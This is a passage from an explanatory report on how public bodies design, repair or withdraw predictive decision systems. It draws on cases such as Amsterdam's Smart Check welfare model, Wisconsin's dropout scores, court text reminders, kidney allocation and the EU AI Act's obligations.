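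The answer is reliable only if the assumptions hold, and the bank's records cannot confirm them. If past discrimination left one group with more debt, that debt still counts as a fair reason to refuse a loan under the first assumption. The second assumption requires someone to know in advance which group the unfairness hurt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption may not hold exactly, and they provide ways to test how much the results would change if the assumptions were wrong.

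### Searching among possible targets

A team can also compare many possible targets before choosing one. CarCorp's data scientists tried only a few, partly because each one took so long to test. Software can now test targets in seconds, but *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) found that faster testing can lead people to choose worse targets.

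The study's 48 participants, all with some training in machine learning, worked with data from a survey of college students during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one task, they chose a target for a model that would predict whether the pandemic had harmed a student's mental health. They could use any of ten survey answers, alone or in pairs, which made 55 possible targets. For each target they tried, the software immediately trained a model and reported how many of the relevant students the model detected.

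Participants who received no recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards ones that were easier to predict. Those who saw the targets ranked by model performance also chose less relevant ones. When the software showed each target's relevance, participants chose targets that were over one standard deviation more relevant, but the resulting models detected fewer students.

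The software scored relevance with a language model that compared a target's description with the goal. Its scores agreed with people's judgements about as well as people agreed with one another. But a description can sound relevant even when the data behind it are misleading. "High medical spending" resembles "high medical need" in wording, so a score like this might not have revealed the mistake in the care management software. Another limitation is that the participants were students who worked for up to 15 minutes on each task, with no employer or deadline to influence them.

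### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is a hard test for redesign because the city followed so much of the usual advice. Officials began work on it in 2019 and wanted to avoid another childcare benefits scandal. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone overpaid has to return the excess. The city also wanted to carry out fewer and better-targeted investigations, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers.

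More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of welfare applications found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect and limited it to 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. When the model flagged an application, one member of staff checked whether the flag was reasonable, a second investigated and a third decided on the benefit, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

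The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, objected. It persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but in March 2022 it still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

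The city tested the model on applications from the previous year, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few agencies do before introducing a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

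That result is a warning for anyone who wants to predict the desert decision. If a designer had assumed, reasonably, that caseworkers' mistakes harmed only migrants, the method would have corrected the records in the wrong direction.

### Why the fairness measures conflicted

The first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show why the city could not satisfy every measure of fairness. The flagged shares, wrongly flagged shares and false positive rates come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the other rows are calculated from them.

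| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Rightly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 20.88% | 35.36% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Underlying rate of "investigation worthy" applications | 47% | 60% |
| Share of those applications that the model flagged | 44% | 59% |

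For Dutch applicants, the false discovery rate is 13.70/34.58, or 39.6%. Dividing the wrongly flagged share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who did not need investigating. For Dutch applicants, this is 13.70/0.2586, or 53%, which leaves 47% who did. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 40% who did not need investigating and 60% who did. These rates describe the city's evaluation data and depend on its staff's judgements, so they are not estimates of how often each group makes mistakes.

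Let p be a group's underlying rate, TPR the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags, FPR the false positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate. Wrong flags make up FPR × (1 − p) of the group and right flags TPR × p. Their ratio must equal FDR/(1 − FDR), so

FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR)

If two groups have different values of p but the same TPR and FDR, their false positive rates (FPRs) must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags, in which case the FPR and FDR are zero in both groups. The impossibility theorem applies only when the groups' underlying rates differ and the model makes some right flags and some wrong ones. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, credit this result to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and a related one to Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

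The theorem rules out exact equality on all the measures at once, but a better model can narrow every gap. Journalists often overstate the theorem. Lighthouse Reports, for example, wrote that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias" by another. But if Amsterdam had halved the wrong flags in both groups and still caught the same investigation-worthy applications, the gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 points to 9, the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 to 4.7, and the gap in the share flagged from 18.5 to 16.5.

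The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, but it does not protect honest applicants equally. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as honest.

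### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. In a hypothetical dataset, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are worth investigating.

| Weight given to each record | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 0.83 | 1.25 |

After weighting, each group counts as 50 applicants worth investigating and 50 others, so nationality no longer predicts the label. This makes the model less likely to rely on features that stand in for nationality.

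In tests on past applications, reweighting almost removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. Internal testing also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could also leave groups such as migrant women worse off without anyone noticing.

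The city then used the model on real applicants in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Pulitzer Center reports that officials had set March as the start. The sources also differ on whether the model replaced caseworkers or both screened the same applications at the same time.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and missed its main goals. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

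Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Another Lighthouse Reports page, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, puts the end in autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry still includes the claim that the model judges applications better and treats most groups more equally than staff do.

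### What went wrong

**The cut-off**, a score of 0.56, probably explains much of the increase in investigations, because the training data contained a much higher share of investigation-worthy cases than caseworkers normally flagged. If the true rates were 50% in the training data and 7% among applicants, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9% probability that a case was worth investigating (odds of 0.56/0.44, multiplied by 0.07/0.93 to adjust for the lower rate). By the cut-off formula, investigating at 9% makes sense only if a needless investigation does at most about a tenth as much harm as a justified one does good. With those rates, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to investigate only people with a real probability of at least 56%.

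Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Raising it would have meant fewer investigations, but would not have explained why the bias reversed.

The calibration problem came from the data, which covered only people the city had already investigated. A correction that balanced those records might not balance a different set of applicants.

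Chance may also have contributed to the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the probability would be about one in thirty. A pilot of this size could therefore raise a serious concern about bias but not settle it. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing.

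The objective had a deeper fault. The city wanted to keep people out of debt, but its label recorded whether an application had seemed to deserve investigation, which officials admitted was open to interpretation. The label also treated mistakes that would lead to large debts the same as minor ones. Reweighting changed how the model treated nationality but left this target in place. The city could have predicted the size of the likely debt or given a weight to the harm of each investigation. Either would have given it a total to compare with its aim.

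The Participation Council objected to the model's **purpose**, and no adjustment to the model would have answered that objection. Its main claim was that the city should not experiment on people who depend on it for their income. The council's 3% figure is not decisive, because the model looked for serious errors as well as fraud, and an honest error can also leave someone in debt. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and had not applied. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments (van Trigt, 2026).

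Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers with their own biases. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so. The city defends its record on trust, but says national law obliges municipalities to punish people. If that is right, the model's designers could not control part of the harm caused by a wrong flag.

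Smart Check therefore failed in more than one way. The cut-off was easy to fix, and better data might have reduced the bias. Fixing both would have made the system more efficient, but the city would still not have justified its target to the people it scored.

### Fixes for a model the buyer cannot change

Amsterdam could at least retrain its own model, but many public bodies buy theirs from companies under contracts that let them adjust little except the scores. McConvey and colleagues studied this problem in early warning systems, which colleges use to identify students who may not finish their courses.

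They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They could not test the company's model, so they built a replica and treated it as a black box. They applied six published methods for making a model's outputs fairer and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had held back.

One method aimed to equalise how often the model recognised successful men and successful women. It met its target, with the following results.

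| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful students correctly predicted to succeed | 96.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Unsuccessful students wrongly predicted to succeed | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |
| Students flagged for help | 12.2% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 8.6% |

The gap between women and men in the first row fell from 3.5 points to 0.3 because the method predicted success for almost everybody, which removed most of the students who needed help from advisers' lists. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on an institution's dashboard converge while the mistakes that affect students stay the same or get worse.

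Another method gave every group nearly the same chance of being flagged by flagging about half of all students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. Two other methods made almost no difference to most groups.

The remaining two methods widened one gap because the researchers had set them up to treat the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The share of unsuccessful international students wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers instead defined disadvantage by predicted success, this method changed nothing, while the other narrowed the gap between the groups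 from 16.1 points to 8.6 but missed more of the domestic students who needed help.

The study covers one college, and nobody knows how closely the replica's predictions match the company's, so the exact error rates may not apply elsewhere. But any buyer could make the same mistaken assumption about group size by applying a standard method without checking which students the model serves badly.

None of the six methods could change the target. The college counts a student as unsuccessful whether they failed, ran out of money or transferred, though these students need different help or none. McConvey and colleagues recommend that contracts give institutions regular audits and the right to retrain a model. With that right, a college could stop counting transfers as unsuccessful or predict financial trouble separately, if it had recorded why students left.

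## Changing the decision or ending the system

A college that cannot retrain the model it rents can still decide what happens to the students the model flags. When the harm comes from the action that follows a score, any organisation can offer help where it used to impose a penalty, serve more people, choose them by a published rule or a lottery, or stop making the decision.

### Help in place of punishment

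Some American courts use a risk score to decide whether to jail a defendant who might miss a court date. Jail ensures attendance, but some people miss court only because they forget the date or misunderstand the instructions. A text message might be enough to get them there.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, tested text message reminders with the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. They randomly assigned about half of 5,709 clients to receive texts seven days, three days and one day before each court date, and the rest to receive none.

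| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| At least one arrest warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed because of a missed date | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Jailing fell by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.6). The texts cost about 60 cents per client per case, so keeping one person out of jail cost roughly $43 in messages, excluding staff and software.

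Earlier trials had mixed results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five. Two, each with more than 20,000 defendants, found large reductions in missed court dates (9.9 and 8.2 percentage points) but covered only minor offences. Two others found smaller reductions that chance could explain, and the fifth, with 946 defendants, found slightly more warrants among people who got a text. The Santa Clara trial included people charged with felonies and found similar effects for them.

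All the clients in the trial were out of jail, so it compared reminders with no reminders. It cannot show how many jailed defendants would have come to court if a judge had released them and sent a text. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 30% chance of missing court. Jailing all of them prevents 30 missed dates but locks up 70 people who would have come anyway. If reminders cut missed dates by a fifth, as they cut warrants for missed first court dates in Santa Clara, they would prevent six without anyone being jailed. To prevent the other 24, a court could try paying for transport or childcare.

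Changing the action also changes how much prediction an organisation needs. The less harm or expense a needless action causes, the lower the cut-off for taking it. A needless text message costs almost nothing, so the organisation can send one to everybody without scoring anyone.

A prediction can still help direct more expensive support. In Santa Clara, 51% of clients sent reminders confirmed that they would attend. Of these, 2.9% received a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who did not confirm. Clients who did not confirm therefore accounted for about 85% of the warrants. Confirming may not have caused anyone to attend, since organised people may be more likely to reply, but the office could still telephone clients who did not reply. The trial did not test such calls.

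### More places or a better ranking

An organisation that offers help can spend its money on predicting who needs help or on helping more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines when each does more good. It measures a system's value, V, as the share of the worst-off people the system reaches. V depends on the share of the population the organisation can serve (α), the share that counts as worst-off (β) and the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains (R²), which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one.

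They then define a prediction-access ratio:

PAR = (gain in V from raising α by Δ) / (gain in V from raising R² by Δ)

A PAR above 1 means that an extra percentage point of capacity reaches more of the worst-off than an extra point of R². The two rarely cost the same, so an office should add capacity only if the cost of an extra point of capacity, divided by the cost of an extra point of R², is less than the PAR. For example, if the PAR is 2 and an extra point of capacity costs €300,000, the office should add places if an extra point of R² costs €200,000 (a cost ratio of 1.5) but improve the model if it costs €100,000 (a cost ratio of 3).

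Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the idea on German employment records covering 274,515 jobseekers. Their model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed and had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted over a year and so counted as long-term. The table gives their results per 1,000 jobseekers, 150 of whom will be long-term unemployed.

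| Places | Long-term unemployed people reached | Share of the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 28% |
| 250 | 84 | 56% |
| About 400 | About 113 | 75% |

With 150 places, a perfect model could reach everyone. With this model, the office needs about 400 places to reach three quarters of them.

At this level of accuracy, adding capacity generally helped more than improving the model by the same number of points. A simplified mathematical version assumes that outcomes and errors follow a bell curve. In that version, small additions to capacity help at least as much as small improvements in prediction whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the office has no more places than people it wants to find.

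Better prediction helps more at two extremes. At one, an office's model explains almost nothing, so the office gives out its places nearly at random. In the German data, such an office gained more from prediction once it could serve 10% of jobseekers. At the other, an office has an almost perfect model and exactly enough places, so only the remaining prediction errors keep it from reaching everyone. Few public programmes are likely to be in that position.

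*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for programmes that aim for the largest total benefit. If help does most people some good, it can be better to help two people than to search for the one who would gain most. Better predictions are also expensive, because they usually require more surveys or medical tests.

The German study assumes that a false positive does no harm. Of the first 100 people the office serves, 58 would have found work within a year, and so would 108 of the next 150. These errors hardly matter if the office is offering job advice. If it were sending fraud inspectors, expanding from 100 people to 250 would nearly triple the number inspected needlessly, so adding capacity is a remedy only for systems that help the people they select.

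### What Wisconsin's dropout scores added

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin scored its middle school pupils on their chance of finishing high school on time. The Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including race, test scores and attendance, and marked about 11% of pupils as high-risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils to find out whether the scores were accurate and whether they helped.

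The scores ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with under 70% of high-risk pupils. But the system scored White pupils as riskier than non-White pupils with the same real chance of graduating. A lower score meant a higher risk, and in groups where 80% of pupils graduated, White pupils scored about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A school working down the list from the highest risk would have reached the White pupils first, although the state had built the system partly to reduce racial gaps.

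To measure the effect of the high-risk label, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off, who were alike except for the label. Being marked high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data, including data on individual pupils, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and local income. They compared the 11% of pupils rated riskiest under each model. In the first model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the second's.

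They argue that the difference does not affect the graduation rate, because help that raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points would do so in either group. They did not test this assumption. Among 1,000 pupils, the individual model selects 110, about 43 of whom will not graduate on time, while the school model's 110 include about 35 such pupils. If the help instead enabled one in eight of these pupils to graduate on time, the individual model would lead to 5.4 extra graduates and the school model to 4.4.

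Even then the gain is about one pupil in 1,000, and the state could weigh it against smaller classes and better buildings, which can only go to whole schools. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produced 10% of its dropouts. The main drawback of targeting schools is that it would pass over a struggling pupil in a successful district. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to places such as New York City, whose population and geography may be very different from Wisconsin's.

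Wisconsin stopped publishing the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, its Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it explored tools that better met the needs of staff and students. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department had never told schools what to do about a high-risk score and had not systematically recorded what help pupils received. As a result, nobody can say what pupils lost, if anything, when the scores ended.

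### Published rules, lotteries and no decision

An organisation that still has to choose among people can use a rule short enough to publish. Wang and colleagues give the example of Covid-19 vaccines in the United States, where officials used categories such as age group and occupation rather than ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. Health workers came early, partly because they were at risk and partly because people thought they deserved it, which a prediction of deaths would not take into account. People could argue about the order and work out roughly when their turn would come.

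Rules also have faults, because well-organised groups can lobby for a place near the front and a few categories cannot capture every difference in need. But the loss from using simple rules may be small. In the German study, a decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper, was only 1% to 8% less effective than the complex model at finding long-term unemployed people. An office could make up that loss by adding places.

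A lottery suits cases where the organisation cannot tell candidates apart. Suppose 180 applicants for 100 training places all meet the standard, and their scores differ by less than the model's usual error. Ranking them would award places based on differences that may only reflect error, and could turn away the same people every year. Drawing lots gives each applicant a 56% chance. It also lets the office learn whether the training works by fairly comparing people who did and did not get a place. Wang and colleagues think lotteries are wrong for decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters more, and few people would accept a judge who jailed people by drawing lots.

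Sometimes the organisation can remove the need for a decision. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that courts could let people resolve less serious cases online. Courts would then not need to predict who will miss an appearance in those cases. A benefits office could likewise simplify a form that causes most of its overpayments.

Shutting down a model without changing anything else returns the decision to staff, as happened when Amsterdam closed Smart Check. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the staff decide.

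### Letting affected people set the objective

Organisations use the word "participation" for arrangements that give people very different amounts of power. In a consultation, the organisation listens but may carry on as planned. In a shared decision, the people affected hold some of the votes. With a veto, they can stop the system on their own. The difference becomes clear when they object. Amsterdam's Participation Council could persuade the city to drop some features, but when it asked the city to end the pilot, the city went ahead anyway, so the council's role was consultative.

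In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students in Wisconsin describe their shock at learning, in their second-to-last year of high school, that the state had been using an algorithm to predict which students would drop out. They objected to the use of race in the scores. A survey of students before 2012 could have revealed that objection a decade earlier.

The American rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors are a working example of a shared decision. A committee of the national transplant network spent about ten years revising them, with surgeons, patients, donors' families and members of the public taking part. Wang and colleagues report that poor accuracy was one reason the early proposal to rank patients by predicted years of life failed. In 32% of pairs of patients, the formula would have predicted shorter survival for the one who lived longer.

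The rules that took effect in December 2014 kept a limited role for prediction. A formula estimated survival from four facts (age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants), and the estimate was used mainly to match the best 20% of kidneys with the 20% of adult patients expected to live longest. For most other kidneys, waiting time counted heavily. Waiting time now began when a patient started dialysis, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to put them on the list.

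People argued over their preferences and compromised on the rules. Those who wanted the most years of life got their way for one fifth of the kidneys, and those who thought everyone should have a turn got most of what they wanted for the rest. The network's board made the final decision, supervised by the federal health department. Federal rules reserved at least a quarter of the board's seats for patients, donors and their families, which gave them votes but not enough to block a decision alone.

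Few agencies would spend ten years on one rule, and the patients with the time and health to attend meetings may not have represented the sickest. A veto would have better protected affected people against a bad new rule, but it could also have preserved the old one, under which patients referred late lost years of waiting time. Vetoes are easier to defend where a system imposes a burden, as a fraud check does, than where it distributes something scarce.

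### Who should have to prove what

At present, an agency can usually introduce a predictive system and leave critics to show that it does harm. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to predictive optimisation and conclude that any such system should instead be presumed illegitimate unless its developer justifies it. They published a rubric of 27 questions, with two to five on each objection, which campaigners can put to an agency and developers can use as a check before launch. They propose that a developer without satisfactory answers should not be allowed to proceed.

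There are moral and practical reasons to make developers prove that a system is justified. Power over other people always needs a justification, so asking for one is not unusual. The developer also has the data, the model and the money to test the system, while critics may need years to obtain a single file, as the journalists who investigated Rotterdam did. Companies gain from secrecy when critics must prove harm, but it counts against them when they must justify the system themselves.

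Wang and colleagues would set a higher standard of proof for governments than for private firms. They would also raise it where people cannot go elsewhere, where the consequences are severe, or where the system hands out burdens instead of opportunities. A court that predicts who should be in jail would have to prove far more than a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday.

The main objection is that this burden protects the existing process, which may be worse. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* accepts that people have long made high-stakes decisions about one another with far less critical examination. Amsterdam found bias when it examined its caseworkers. In Larimer County, Colorado, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when child welfare staff could see a risk score. Requiring the developers to answer every question before that tool could be used might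 have left more children injured, and nobody would have attributed those injuries to the requirement.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the partial reply that public bodies surround individual officials with safeguards, such as written reasons and appeals, because officials are inconsistent and their reasoning is hard to discern. A new model can weaken those safeguards, so anyone proposing one should have to show that it preserves them. But an official's duty to give reasons does not guarantee a good decision, and this reply does not help a child whom screeners overlook.

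A fairer version of the burden would require the developer to show that the system is better for the people affected than both the current process and simpler alternatives, and would require the agency to audit its own staff by the same measures. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' view that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including closure, would do serious harm. If staff refuse 2,000 eligible people a year and a model would refuse 1,000, each year of delay means that 1,000 more eligible people are refused benefits. The developer can make that argument only if someone has counted the staff's errors, so the rule would give developers and agencies a reason to measure human decisions too.

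Where a mistake is easy to reverse, the proof could come from a small randomised trial. A trial that risked wrongful arrests or child removals would be much harder to justify, so in those cases the developer should have to produce stronger evidence beforehand.

### What the law can stop

The European Union's AI Act can ban a system because of its purpose. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, since 2 December 2026.

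The bans are narrow. The ban on predicting crime, as adopted in 2024, covers assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits, so police may still use software to support a human assessment that rests on facts linked to a crime. A system that predicts welfare overpayments from benefit records would probably fall outside all nine bans.

Such an office is more likely to be running a "high-risk" system, a category that includes some systems controlling access to essential public services. The obligations for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated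 products.

The postponed rules include the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the 2024 text, public bodies and some private ones must describe how they will use a high-risk system, whom it will affect, how it could harm those people and how they will respond if it does. An honest assessment would reveal omitted harms. But the organisation writes the assessment itself and sends the results to a regulator, and the Act does not require anyone to approve the goal.

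Rights to reasons and appeal mostly concern individual decisions, so a successful appeal corrects one case but leaves the system's objective in place. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions. People can contest the ones it allows and ask for a human review. An office that has a caseworker sign off on each decision can argue that the restriction doesn't apply, but the EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that a credit score itself counts as a fully automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

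American public bodies often must also have a rational basis for their rules. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that a rule can violate due process if it does nothing to advance the government's stated goal, and that private companies have no general duty of this kind. A court applying this test can strike down a label that has nothing to do with the goal, but it would not usually object to the goal itself.

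| Legal route | Position in December 2026 | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act prohibitions | In force | The objective, for nine listed practices |
| Fundamental rights assessment | From 2 December 2027 for most public decision systems | The procedure, though it may expose a harmful objective |
| Right to reasons and human review | In force in the EU, mainly for fully automated decisions | The individual decision |
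| Rational basis requirement | In force for American public bodies | Whether the rule serves the stated goal |
| Constitutional rights | Depends on the country | The objective, if it conflicts with a protected right |

Legal challenge had its strongest result in South Africa, where a judge struck down the automated checks on relief grants because they excluded people entitled to social assistance. The government's appeal is still undecided, so even a successful challenge may take years to change what happens to applicants.

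### Repair, replace or withdraw

An organisation reviewing a system could ask the following questions in order. If mistakes are severe and hard to reverse, it should suspend the system while it answers them.

1. Would the result be acceptable if the system did its task perfectly? If not, withdraw it from that task.
2. Does the action help the people selected, or is there a good enough reason to burden them? If not, change the action before working on the model.
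3. Does anyone need to rank individuals? If the organisation could serve everyone eligible, or choose by a published rule or a lottery, compare those options with the model.
4. If a ranking would still help, can the organisation obtain a label that matches its aim, count the omitted harms and change the model? If so, repair it.
5. Is the repaired system better for the people affected than the simpler options and the existing human process? If nobody can show this by a fixed date, withdraw it.

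A hypothetical public housing office has 5,000 tenants, 400 of whom fall two months behind on their rent each year. A model predicts which tenants will fall behind, and the office sends the 200 with the highest scores a formal warning that begins the eviction process. Of those 200, 90 do fall behind and 110 would have paid anyway. The office says its aim is to collect the rent and keep people in their homes.

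Even a perfect model would send eviction warnings to 400 tenants before they had missed a payment, which works against keeping them housed. The office should therefore stop the warnings immediately, however accurate the scores become. It could instead send reminders and offer visits from a debt adviser. The court trials suggest that reminders help people who forget, but tenants who cannot afford the rent need something else, so the office would have to test both the reminders and the visits.

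Texts can go to all 5,000 tenants without any ranking. The advisers have time for only 200 visits, so the office considers a published rule under which any tenant who is a month behind or has lost a job qualifies for one. Suppose 260 tenants qualify, 104 of whom would otherwise fall two months behind. If the office chose 200 of the 260 by lot, it would reach about 80 of the 104, compared with 90 if it followed the model. But if the money spent on the model would pay for 40 more visits, the office would reach about 96 under the rule.

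With these figures, the office should replace the model. If the same money paid for only ten more visits, the rule would reach 84, and the model might be worth keeping for offering help. The office would then have to check whether the extra tenants the model reached kept their homes, and whether it missed those who most needed a visit. The office could also give the tenants' association a vote on the rule and a veto over any return to automatic eviction warnings.
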